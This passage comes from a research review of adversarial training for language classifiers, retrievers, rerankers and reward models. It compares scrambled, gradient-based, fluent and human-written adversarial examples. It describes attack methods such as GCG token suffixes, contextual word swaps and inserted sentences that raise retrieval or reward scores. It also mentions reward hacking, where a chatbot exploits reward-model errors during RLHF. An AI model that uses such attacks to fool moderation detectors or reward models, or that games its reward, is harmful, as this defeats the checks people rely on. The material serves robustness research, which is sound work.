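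The average edit counts are also limited as a measure because they count each failed attack as 512 edits. On the ordinary reranker, 6.2% of contextual-swap attacks failed, which implies that the successful ones averaged about 60 edits. After scrambling training, 9.3% failed and the successful ones averaged about 74, so roughly half of the rise from 87.6 to 115 comes from the extra failures. Small differences in the table mean little for the same reason. The tests on reward models used 300 rejected responses, so a single attack that failed instead of succeeding after 50 edits would add about 1.5 to the average.

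### How natural the contextual swaps are

The contextual swaps produce more natural text than HotFlip does, but the result still doesn't read like ordinary writing. One attack started with a passage about trees and the query "is caffeine an narcotic". After 113 swaps, the passage ended with rats that "rapidly begin craving coffee". HotFlip's version is far less readable and inserts "rhythmwave" and "brasil prison" into the text about trees.

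The swaps had also moved the passage towards the topic of the query. It still doesn't answer the question, but a retriever has some reason to score it higher than a passage about trees alone. In another example, the rejected response gave instructions for a harmful project. After 195 swaps, its ending called the content dangerous and said that producing it was illegal, so a reward model has some reason to prefer this version to the original.

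Label preservation is therefore a problem here too. Some successful attacks may have partly changed which text deserves the higher score, and training shouldn't stop a model from responding to that change. Tamber and colleagues similarly think that many single contextual swaps may be valid in context. If such cases are common, the table understates how much training helped against real errors.

### Inserted sentences

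Another group of attacks leaves the original text intact and adds something fluent. In sentence insertion, the attacker puts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage or a preferred response. The sentences came from web pages and Wikipedia, with separate sets for training and testing. Sometimes a language model blended the sentence into the text. An attack succeeds if it raises the score at all, so the success rates below, in percent, include some trivial increases.

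| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 31.2 | 21.1 | 2.33 |
| Scrambling | 29.5 | 23.0 | 1.79 |
| HotFlip | 30.2 | 21.8 | 2.04 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 28.2 | 20.1 | 1.99 |
| Paraphrases | 29.6 | 21.1 | 2.23 |
| Inserted content | 10.2 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Only training on inserted content made a large difference. Scrambling and HotFlip training helped the retriever and the reward model a little but made the reranker slightly worse. A related attack inserts the search query into an irrelevant passage. The strongest training on perturbed embeddings raised that attack's success rate against the reranker from 3.08% to 4.86%, but it also produced the reranker with the best search results in the study.

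Paraphrase training transferred to inserted sentences as poorly as training on scrambled text did, even though paraphrases are fluent. The poor transfer from scrambled text is therefore weak evidence for the off-manifold argument. A simpler explanation is that insertion exploits a different weakness. An inserted sentence leaves all the original evidence in place, so the model has to learn that irrelevant material should not raise a score, and it doesn't learn this from misspellings or paraphrases.

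Transfer in the other direction supports this explanation. Training on inserted content didn't help the retriever against contextual swaps, and it left the reranker slightly easier to attack. On the reward model, it raised the number of edits needed by 51% for both contextual swaps and HotFlip. If the fluency of the training text decided what a model learned, the gain should have been larger against contextual swaps, the more natural attack.

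### Loss and task performance

If the off-manifold argument is right, training on unnatural examples should also leave performance on ordinary text unchanged. Tamber and colleagues measured how well search models placed relevant passages among their first ten results, averaged over twelve test sets. They also measured how often reward models chose the better response, averaged over two benchmarks. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

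| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 57.0 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| Scrambling | 57.4 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| HotFlip | 56.8 | 61.5 | 63.2 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 58.1 | 62.2 | 63.3 |
| Inserted content | 57.0 | 61.9 | 63.4 |
| Paraphrases | 57.3 | 62.3 | 62.7 |

Performance often improved on the search tasks and changed little on the reward benchmarks. Scrambled text did about as well as paraphrases. Perturbed embeddings gave the largest gain on the retriever, in line with the earlier results on BERT. Most of these differences were less than a point, and some could be due to chance in training.

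Loss on held-out data from the training sources fell in 14 of the 15 cases and stayed the same in the other. This is weaker evidence than it seems because Tamber and colleagues chose the middle strength of each method to minimize this loss. They did not use the test sets in the table to make that choice, and the results on those sets at least show that a model can train on badly garbled text without losing much ability to handle ordinary text.

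### Paraphrases that nobody chose to fool the model

The weak results for paraphrases don't show that fluent adversarial examples are ineffective, because these paraphrases weren't adversarial. A language model reworded each text once, with instructions to keep its meaning, tone and errors, and no one searched for a rewording that the scoring model got wrong.

HotFlip derived its edits from the model's own gradient. Scrambling used no gradient, but its penalty applied only when an edit raised the score, so training concentrated on edits that would help an attacker. The paraphrase penalty applied to differences between the two scores in either direction. The methods therefore differ in the loss function as well as the text, and either difference could explain the gap.

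A fairer test would generate several paraphrases of each bad text, check that none had become a better text, and train on the highest-scoring one with the same penalty used for scrambled texts. The insertion experiment comes closest. Its training examples are made of fluent sentences, its penalty has the same form as the one for scrambling, and it worked very well against the attack it imitated. But the sentences don't belong together, so a reader would find the whole text odd.

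### A fluent attacker

Reward models also face an attacker that writes whole responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns to write responses that a reward model scores highly. The language model can raise its scores by exploiting the reward model's errors without writing better responses, a problem known as reward hacking.

Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with an ordinary reward model, and again with reward models of the same size trained on a combination of scrambling, HotFlip, perturbed embeddings and inserted content, but no paraphrases. Another language model compared pairs of responses to 1,774 prompts. It chose the response from the chatbot with an adversarially trained reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the other response in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The chatbots with adversarially trained reward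 models also drifted less from the original chatbot during training.

This is modest evidence that training on mostly unnatural examples can help against fluent text that exploits a model. Better accuracy may explain some of the benefit. One of the two adversarially trained reward models scored 67.8 on the benchmarks, compared with 66.9 for the ordinary one. But the other scored only 67.1, and its chatbots did about as well as the first one's, so accuracy probably doesn't explain all of the benefit. The experiment can't separate the effect of the inserted sentences from that of the garbled text.

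### Nonsense at the end of a text

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of language models as classifiers, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The tasks included recognizing spam, positive film reviews and harmless responses. All their attacks add a short string of tokens to a text and leave the rest unchanged, which largely avoids the problem that swapping words can change the correct label. Two of the tasks are constructed so that the added tokens can't change the label, and for the others the researchers checked a sample by hand.

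The simplest attack adds ten random tokens and tries again with new ones until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. GCG, a stronger attack, starts with ten arbitrary tokens and uses the gradient to improve them one at a time. BEAST builds a 25-token string from a small language model's predictions. Its strings are more predictable than those of the other attacks, and on a sample of texts they passed a perplexity filter.

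In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more texts using the current model, added the attacked texts to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. They favored recent examples and those with high loss, and they strengthened the attack as training went on. The examples therefore never became as outdated as in the experiments that add them only once.

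On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds of adversarial training, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. Both results fit the off-manifold argument, which predicts that training on nonsense protects well against similar nonsense and has little effect on how models classify real text. They also show that unnaturalness alone doesn't explain the weak results of many earlier retraining experiments.

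Training against GCG also protected models from a version of GCG that ran for 128 steps, twice the maximum in training. It protected models of every size from BEAST too, without levelling off. BEAST's strings are more predictable than GCG's, so this is a small step towards fluent text. But BEAST was also the weaker attack, so the result doesn't show that training on nonsense would stop a strong attack that uses fluent text.

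Moving the nonsense made the test harder. When the attacker put it 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the beginning, no model had reliable protection, though Howe and colleagues ran that test only once because of its cost. Nonsense at the start of a text is surely as unnatural as nonsense at the end. Zhang and colleagues draw the space off the manifold as one region, but a classifier can apparently learn about one part of it and remain wrong in another.

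### What larger models gain from random tokens

Random tokens are the least informative training examples in these experiments. Training on them lowered GCG's success rate against small Pythia models from above 95% to below 75%, but it helped larger models less.

Howe and colleagues suspect that small models use simple rules to recognize attacked text, so seeing many examples with unexpected endings is enough to help them. Larger models would already have learned to handle such endings and would need training on more sophisticated attacks to improve. They also note that attack success rates started at different levels, and simple methods may be enough to lower a rate from nearly 100% but not to push it below 50%.

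This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the amount of training also varied with model size. To use similar amounts of computation on each model, they trained the smallest on random tokens for up to 250 rounds and the largest for only 5. Some of the difference may come from how many examples each model saw. Comparing models that GCG initially fools equally often, after equal numbers of rounds, would distinguish between these explanations.

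If the suggestion is right, it qualifies the advice to avoid unnatural examples. Whether such examples help would depend on what a model has already learned, and random garbage would be less useful for large models than for the small classifiers of 2019. This wouldn't mean that large models need fluent examples, because GCG's strings are also nonsense, and large models learned from them in fewer rounds than small ones did.

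### Size without adversarial training

Larger models aren't consistently more robust before adversarial training. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

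The pattern is equally irregular for reward models. Tamber and colleagues attacked three Skywork models, which others had trained on 26 million pairs of responses, apparently without adversarial training. Contextual swaps needed 111 edits against the 1-billion-parameter model, 180 against the 3-billion model and 118 against the 8-billion model. Sentence insertion raised the score more often as model size increased, from 0.46% of the time to 2.01%.

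The 3-billion Skywork model started from the same language model as the reward model in the tables above. Attacks on that reward model needed only 48.6 edits without adversarial training and 140 after the strongest HotFlip training. More and better ordinary data may therefore improve robustness more than any of these adversarial methods, although the two models' training also differed in other ways. Pretraining also mattered in the Bangla experiments of Ahmed and colleagues, where the most robust model, MuRIL, was trained on many Indian languages rather than mainly on Bangla.

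Model size has a clearer effect once adversarial training begins. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because each round takes more. At every size that Howe and colleagues tested, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Today's leading models are far larger than the ones tested, so any claim that the advantage would disappear at their size is an extrapolation.

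### Detectors of harmful content

People who post abuse or rumors have reason to disguise them, so people who build detectors need defenses against edits they haven't seen. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, compared defenses for detectors of hate speech, rumors and extremist posts. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over 20 runs, for BERT on tweets that journalists had labeled as rumors or non-rumors.

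| Defense | Misspellings | Synonyms | Rephrasing by a language model | Edits at several levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 | 58.3 | 43.6 | 75.0 |
| Adversarial texts added to training | 50.6 | 48.7 | 39.7 | 63.4 |
| Perturbed embeddings in training | 56.3 | 57.1 | 43.6 | 72.1 |
| Averaging over rewordings | 16.0 | 16.4 | 23.3 | 31.9 |

Adding adversarial texts to the training data helped least against rephrasing, which is probably the most fluent of the four attacks. Perturbed embeddings made almost no difference against any of the four. The comparison doesn't include a BERT model trained only on rephrased texts, so it can't show whether training on fluent examples would have helped as much against rephrasing as against the other attacks.

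In the last row, a language model writes several fluent versions of each incoming post at classification time, and the system averages the detector's answers. This cut the attack success rate by 72% for misspellings and synonyms but by only 46% for rephrasing. That pattern fits the geometric picture, because rewriting should bring an oddly worded post back among ordinary ones but has less to correct in a post that already reads well. Random variation in the rewritings may also hinder the attacker's search, as with the manifold defense of Nguyen and Luu.

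In a second experiment, Chai and colleagues trained an ensemble of five detectors on a mixture of misspelled, synonym-swapped and rephrased posts. They tested it on new posts with the same kinds of edits and on an attack held out of training that makes edits at several levels. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 81.7% to 85.6% under the attacks used in training and from 79.3% to 82.9% under the new one. The gain transferred almost completely, but the new attack also changes characters and words, so it wasn't wholly unfamiliar. Mixing natural and unnatural examples seems sensible for a defender who can't predict the next attack, though this experiment doesn't show how much each kind contributed.

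A study of toxicity detectors shows how a test can make a defense look better than it is. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* reports that switching off one attention head in RoBERTa raised accuracy on attacked Wikipedia comments by 70.4 points, matching or beating adversarial training. But the test contained only comments that had fooled the intact model, so that model's accuracy started near zero, and nobody ran new attacks on the altered model. At most 583 of the 2,415 comments were toxic, so a detector that labeled every comment harmless would have scored at least about 76%. On a second set of comments, about half of them toxic, the same kind of change raised accuracy by only 23.5 points, and training on additional data worked better.

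## Training on adversarial examples written by people

Programs that write fluent adversarial examples often change a text's meaning by accident, which can make its label wrong. This makes it hard to separate the effect of fluency from the effect of wrong labels. Some researchers have instead paid people to write the texts and other people to check the labels. If fluent adversarial examples help a classifier more than other training text does, these human-written examples should be among the most helpful.

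The writers compose new sentences instead of editing existing ones, so they have far more freedom than the crowd workers in Mozes and colleagues' study, who could replace only single words. A new sentence also has no original label to preserve, so it gets the label its writer intended, and the accuracy of that label depends on the checkers.

### Writing, fooling and checking

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, applied this procedure to natural language inference (NLI), another name for textual entailment. Each writer received a short passage and a target label, and had to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would get wrong. After each attempt the writer saw the model's probability for every label and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. When the model misclassified a hypothesis, two other workers checked the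 target label, and a third settled disagreements.

One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field and left while the crowd chanted its name. The writer's hypothesis was that the crowd "believed they knew the name of the goose". This follows from the passage, but the model labeled it neutral. The hypothesis reads naturally, and the model made a reasoning mistake.

They ran three rounds, each with new passages and a stronger model trained on the earlier rounds' texts. The share of texts that were confirmed errors fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third, which had more varied passages. The final training set has 162,865 examples, including texts that the model labeled correctly, which nobody checked. Only 9.5% of all texts were confirmed errors, so most of the training set consists of failed attempts to fool the model.

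### Results on Adversarial NLI

To test how useful these texts are for training, Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with them and kept the total size the same. The ordinary data came from SNLI and from MNLI, a similar dataset drawn from many kinds of writing. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
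| Ordinary data only | 48.0 | 24.8 | 31.1 | 93.2 | 90.8 |
| Partly adversarial data | 73.3 | 42.4 | 40.5 | 93.3 | 90.8 |

Accuracy on new adversarial texts rose by 9 to 25 points, while accuracy on ordinary text stayed the same. Most training on word swaps lowered accuracy on ordinary text, so this result is better, but if the argument for fluent examples is right, that accuracy should have risen. It may not have risen because SNLI's premises are short image captions, while the adversarial passages mostly come from Wikipedia and other longer texts. Both are real language, but they may lie far apart in the model's vector space.

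Much of the gain in robustness in rounds 2 and 3 could come from learning how the writers tend to phrase hypotheses for each label. In a separate test, a classifier given only the hypotheses, without the passages, reached 46.3% in round 2 and 42.8% in round 3, compared with 48.9% and 44.4% for the full classifier. The gain was also smaller on texts by people who had written nothing for the training set, at about 18 points versus 23 on the whole test set.

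The classifier's gains depended on what the writers had written about. In a sample of round 1 texts, 38% relied on numbers or quantities, and adding the adversarial data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. Accuracy on a test with spelling errors hardly changed, going from 86.2% to 86.3%.

### A randomized study of question answering

Adversarial NLI has no control group of ordinary hypotheses about the same passages. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) included a comparable control group in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, an unusually well-designed study. The geometric argument applies only loosely to question answering, because the model selects a stretch of the passage as its answer instead of choosing between a few labels.

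Researchers randomly assigned 741 writers to fool BERT, to fool another model called ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model present. Each group wrote five questions for each of the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Writers earned a base rate of 75 cents for five questions, plus 15 cents for each question that fooled the model.

The researchers built two training sets of about 11,300 questions each from the BERT group's questions. One contained the questions that had fooled BERT, and the other was a random sample of the same writers' questions on the same passages. A third set of the same size came from the writers who had no model. The table shows the percentage of questions that RoBERTa answered exactly right, averaged over three adversarial test sets and twelve other datasets. In the last two columns, the training data also included 23,100 ordinary questions from an existing dataset.

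| New training questions | Adversarial tests | Other tests | Adversarial tests, with existing data | Other tests, with existing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Ordinary | 24.3 | 43.9 | 28.7 | 47.7 |
| Adversarial writers, random choice | 33.5 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Adversarial writers, fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 | 36.9 | 42.2 |

Training on either set from the adversarial writers improved results on adversarial tests that other researchers had collected. On eleven of the twelve other datasets, training on the questions that had fooled BERT gave worse results than training on ordinary questions. The exception was DROP, which its makers had also built adversarially. Adding these fluent adversarial questions to the existing data lowered the average score on the twelve datasets by more than 4 points.

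On all twelve datasets, models trained on randomly chosen questions did better than models trained on questions that had fooled the model, whether or not training also included the existing data. The two sets had the same writers and passages, so the difference comes from selecting questions that the model got wrong. This selection skews the mix of questions. In held-out samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so questions about them seldom fooled it.

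Wrong answers in the data may be another cause. Kaushik and colleagues had workers check about 20% of the questions, and they discarded a writer's work only if at least a fifth of the checked questions failed. When a writer marks the wrong answer, a model that answers correctly appears to have made an error. Suppose 5% of the 50,000 questions written against BERT were marked with wrong answers, and BERT gave a different answer to each. Those 2,500 questions would make up about 18% of the roughly 13,600 counted as fooling BERT, but only about 5% of a random sample of all 50,000.

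### Twenty rounds on ten passages

A single round collects examples that expose the faults of one model, and many of those faults may be peculiar to it. The results in Adversarial NLI suggest this. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa was 17 points more accurate than BERT on round 1, where the writers had targeted BERT, but no better than BERT on rounds 2 and 3, where they had targeted RoBERTa.

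Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, studied the effect of many more rounds. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages and two labels, entailed or not. One group of writers wrote without a model, one wrote against the same RoBERTa model throughout, and one wrote against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses a round for 20 rounds. At least three other workers labeled each hypothesis, and the researchers kept it only if three out of three or four out of five agreed. This left 7,684 hypotheses from the group without a model, 7,102 from the group with the fixed model and 6,911 from the group with the updated one.

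The main test used about 1,000 hypotheses that researchers wrote for the same passages without a model. For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the highest accuracy. By round 20, the order had reversed, and the classifier trained against the updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. The classifier trained on the fixed model's data scored between the other two, and all the differences were statistically significant.

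This is the best evidence that fluent adversarial examples can improve accuracy on ordinary text, because the comparison texts were also written by people and were slightly more numerous. A different model, ALBERT, reached 85.8% after training on the updated model's data and 83.1% after training on ordinary data, so the advantage doesn't come only from RoBERTa's own faults. But the researchers wrote much of the test themselves and meant it to be challenging, which may have favored the adversarial data.

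Wallace and colleagues attributed the result to variety. Hypotheses written against the updated model contained more distinct words and word pairs, resembled one another less, and averaged 12.1 words instead of 10.1. Their syntax also grew more complex over the rounds. Such texts may be hard to learn from in small numbers, which would explain the slow start. Each also took longer to write and check, and cost about twice as much.

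The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Kaushik and colleagues had about three training questions per passage and tested mostly on other kinds of text. Wallace and colleagues had nearly 700 hypotheses per passage and tested on the same ten passages. On other NLI datasets, all three of their kinds of training gave about the same accuracy as the original model. More rounds seem to help a classifier cover a narrow domain, but no experiment here shows that they improve accuracy outside it.

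Hate speech detection is a more typical classification task. For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to write and label about 40,000 texts over four rounds. Classifiers from later rounds were harder to trick and did better on HateCheck, a separate set of test cases for hate speech detectors. Later classifiers presumably had more training data, so part of the gain may come from the extra data.

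### Language models as the writers

Language models can now write adversarial examples at much lower cost than people can. *VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 4 Scout to write new hypotheses for SNLI premises and kept those that a RoBERTa classifier got wrong, provided that three other language models all agreed on the label. Training on these examples together with ordinary data raised accuracy on SNLI from 88.5% to 92.6%.

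Checking the labels mattered more than having many examples. In one test, a single judge approved 16,147 texts, and training on them gave 91.0% accuracy on SNLI. Requiring three judges to agree left 6,438 texts but raised accuracy to 92.1%. Adding fluent paraphrases instead lowered accuracy to 84.7%.

The reported gain on Adversarial NLI, from 75.0% to 81.0%, is harder to believe. Nie and colleagues measured only 31.1% for RoBERTa trained on both SNLI and MNLI, so a baseline of 75.0% suggests a different test set or a problem with the scoring. A follow-up, *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), groups the classifier's errors by type and learns which types to train on. Its headline accuracies on all three NLI datasets match the earlier ones to two decimal places, so they are no evidence that the new selection method helped.

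Adversarial examples may help partly because they are complex, even if they don't fool a model. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) reports that machine-written NLI examples are often too simple, and that asking for more complex ones improved accuracy on both easy and hard datasets from other sources. More extreme rewriting isn't always better, though. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) found that training a detector of AI-written text on passages paraphrased once by a program made it robust to further paraphrasing, but that paraphrasing them twice added little.

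*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) likewise trains chatbots on prompts sampled from a language model, to cover more of natural language.

### The missing comparison with unnatural text

The studies with human writers compare adversarial text with ordinary text, and both are fluent. They can show the effect of having writers try to fool a model, but not whether fluent adversarial examples work better than unnatural ones. To test that, Wallace and colleagues would have needed a fourth group of about 7,000 misspelled or synonym-swapped hypotheses about the same passages, with labels checked just as carefully.

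In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) made a small comparison of this kind with machine-written text. Their method, which has black-box and white-box versions, finds the words that most influence a classifier's answer, then uses GPT-2 to write a new text from those words and the opposite label. They fine-tuned a hate speech classifier on 150 examples from each method and tested it on HateCheck. They measured performance with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100.

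| Training examples | Judged natural | Fooled the classifier | HateCheck score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 |
| TextFooler | 53% | 69% | 55.6 |
| HotFlip, whole words | 27% | 30% | 55.9 |
| GPT-2, black-box | 67% | 30% | 55.9 |
| GPT-2, white-box | 73% | 21% | 56.7 |

The most natural texts gave the largest gain. They had also fooled the classifier least often, so their advantage may have little to do with being adversarial. HotFlip's texts did as well as the black-box version's, although people judged them natural less than half as often. With 150 examples and differences of about a point, the whole ranking could be due to chance. On a hard subset of SNLI, none of the four sets changed the score by more than 0.13 points.

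## Does the model learn the task or learn to spot the attack?

A classifier can fit its adversarial training examples without getting better at its task. It may memorize them or learn to recognize some mark that the attack leaves on a text. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* attributes weak results to the examples being far from natural text, but either of these problems can produce weak results with natural examples too.

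### Memorized examples

The classifier that Alzantot and colleagues retrained got nearly all of its 1,000 added reviews right, but it was no more robust than the original, which the attack had fooled 97% of the time. Wrong labels probably weren't the main reason retraining didn't help, since when 20 volunteers labeled 100 attacked reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original labels.

The classifier didn't resist even the same attack, which looks more like memorization than the off-manifold account. The boundary may have moved only close to each added text. The attack could change up to 20 words in a 100-word review, so each added text had an enormous number of neighbors that the classifier had never seen.

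Testing the retrained classifier on texts that had fooled the original but were not used in retraining would have helped to answer this question. The CAT-Gen experiments included such a test, and training on some of the genetic attack's texts did help the classifier with others from that attack. So a classifier can learn something general about an attack's output and still be fooled when an attacker searches for new texts against it.

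Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, generated new adversarial examples in every training epoch, and their attack's success rate gradually fell. The share of words the attack had to replace rose at first, then fell. They think the model learned to handle heavily edited texts first. Those texts are presumably also the easiest to recognize as edited, so the model may have started by learning signs of the attack. On IMDB, the model's accuracy on unedited reviews gradually declined.

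### Ignoring the last sentence

The clearest case of a shortcut comes from question answering. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a distracting sentence to the end of a paragraph. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the model correctly answered John Elway. After they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered Jeff Dean.

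Their program, AddSent, builds such a sentence by changing names, numbers and adjectives in the question, choosing a fake answer of the right type, and combining the two into a statement. Crowd workers then correct the grammar. For training, Jia and Liang skipped the corrections because of the cost and added one uncorrected sentence to each paragraph.

Retraining apparently taught the model to ignore a paragraph's last sentence and to reject a short list of names. It raised the model's F1 score against AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4, while the score on ordinary paragraphs slipped from 75.8 to 75.1. (F1 here measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100.) Jia and Liang then put the distracting sentence at the start of the paragraph and changed the fake answers, so that "Jeff Dean" became "Charles Babbage". Against this version, retraining raised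 the score only from 34.3 to 39.2.

Neither result fits the idea that fluency determines what a model learns. The raw training sentences were sometimes ungrammatical, yet training on them gave strong protection against corrected sentences of the same kind. Moving a sentence, which hardly affects how natural it is, removed most of the protection.

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested whether more variety would remove the shortcut. They put the distracting sentences in random positions and drew the fake answers from all answers of the same type in the training data. The table gives F1 scores for a stronger model.

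| Training | Ordinary paragraphs | Distractor at the end | Distractor at the start | At the start, with new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 46.85 |
| With varied distractors | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 77.06 |

The main shortcut was the position of the distractor sentence. Moving it lowered the score of the model trained with AddSent by 28 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5. A model trained with distractors only at the start had the reverse weakness, scoring 79.81 when the distractor was at the start and 60.22 when it was at the end.

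The model trained on varied distractors may still have relied on a shortcut, because all the test sentences came from much the same rules for rewording a question. But there is some sign that it learned more about the task. Wang and Bansal gave the model an extra input that marked synonyms and antonyms shared between the question and the paragraph. With ordinary training, this input raised the score against AddSent by only 2 points. Combined with varied adversarial training, it brought the score to 78.91 and almost eliminated the loss on ordinary paragraphs. The adversarial examples had apparently led the model to use the information about antonyms.

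In the geometric picture, AddSent training corrected the decision boundary for one group of attacked texts but left it wrong for a neighboring group. The same happened when models trained on texts with nonsense at the end were tested on texts with nonsense at the beginning.

### What label should garbled text have?

Keeping an edited text's original label assumes the text still has a correct label. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, studied edits that destroy a text's meaning, such as shuffling the words, sorting them alphabetically or dropping half of them. They argue that the edited texts have no correct label.

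The classifiers still gave confident answers to damaged texts. On textual entailment, RoBERTa kept its original answer for 79% of hypotheses after their words were sorted, with an average confidence of about 95%. People were asked to reconstruct and label texts with nine kinds of damage. They labelled 35% correctly, about what they would get by guessing among three labels, compared with 77% for intact texts. On damaged film reviews they got 49% right, which was also no better than guessing.

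Gupta and colleagues also trained classifiers only on shuffled text with the original labels and tested them on ordinary text. On film reviews, accuracy was 91.97%, compared with 94.04% after ordinary training. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that unnatural text teaches a classifier little about real sentences. Shuffled reviews may lie close to real ones in the model's vector space because they contain the same words. Alternatively, the classifier may apply what it learns from text off the manifold to sentences on it.

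As a remedy, Gupta and colleagues added an "invalid" label and trained RoBERTa to assign it to damaged texts. The table shows accuracy on clean texts and the share of damaged texts the classifier recognized, both in percent.

| Task | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, with "invalid" label | Damaged texts recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (MNLI) | 87.31 | 85.44 | 97.10 |
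| Duplicate questions | 90.70 | 90.08 | 95.24 |
| Film reviews | 94.04 | 92.78 | 96.35 |

They say this does not reduce performance, but accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.9 points on these tasks. With the extra label, the classifier also learns to recognize particular kinds of damage. After training on shuffled text, it recognized more than 99% of sorted and reversed texts but only 33% of texts with dropped words. After training on hypotheses made by sorting the premise's words, it recognized 1% of texts in which random words had replaced the less important ones.

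Keeping the original label makes sense when a reader can still understand the text, as in "there is no plaesure in watching a child suffer". If a moderation system labeled every misspelled threat "invalid", someone would have to review them all. The "invalid" label makes more sense when readers can't agree on any answer, provided the system can do something useful with a rejected text, such as asking the user to rephrase it. Keeping the original label extends the boundary between positive and negative into the region of garbled text, while adding an "invalid" label puts a new boundary around the real sentences.

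If the edit produces a clear but different meaning, the text needs a new label. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) shows what can go wrong when training only teaches a model to keep its answer after an edit. On an entailment task, training with SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms, cut the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT from 36.6% to 10.6%. The paper also tested attacks that replace a word with its antonym, which usually changes the correct answer. These attacks succeeded when the model kept its original answer, and SAFER raised their success rate from 57.5% to 63.3% for BERT and from 55.9% to 67.2% for RoBERTa.

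Some of the "synonyms" may have caused this side effect. Chen and colleagues took them from word vectors in which opposites often lie close together, so some training examples may have had their meaning reversed but kept the old label. Training with A2T had little of this side effect. On BERT, it lowered the synonym attack's success rate to 21.7% and left the antonym attack's at 56.5%. When Chen and colleagues instead trained BERT to keep synonym edits close to the original in its vector space and push antonym edits away, the success rates were 25.7% for the synonym attack and 34.3% for the antonym attack.

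### Robustness without any learning

A classifier can also score better under attack without learning anything. Most black-box attacks find their way by watching the classifier's confidence change, so a classifier whose confidence barely moves is hard to attack even if its answers are just as fragile. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, demonstrated this by dividing a trained classifier's scores $l_i$ by a number $T$, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities:

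$$P(c\mid x;T)=\frac{e^{\,l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{\,l_i/T}}$$

Suppose a review scores 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", and an edit lowers the first score to 1. At temperature $T=1$, confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73, and the attacker knows that the edit helped. At $T=0.1$, it falls from almost 1 to 0.99995, which is easy to miss. Changing the temperature doesn't change which score is higher, so the classifier's answers stay the same.

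On one-sentence film reviews, a low temperature made DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, overconfident and raised its accuracy from 17.8% to 54.4% under the TextFooler attack and from 20.1% to 65.6% under the DeepWordBug attack. The decision boundary had not moved, and most of the apparent gain disappeared when the attacker readjusted the temperature. Some forms of adversarial training make a classifier this overconfident by accident, so a rise in robust accuracy doesn't by itself show that the boundary has improved.

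Raina and colleagues also trained the classifier on DeepWordBug's misspellings. Accuracy rose by 17 points under DeepWordBug but by only 3 to 6 points under three word-swapping attacks. The off-manifold argument predicts this pattern, but a classifier that had learned to read misspellings would also produce it. Accuracy on clean text fell by 1.8 points, which the argument doesn't predict.

### Detecting and rewriting suspect text

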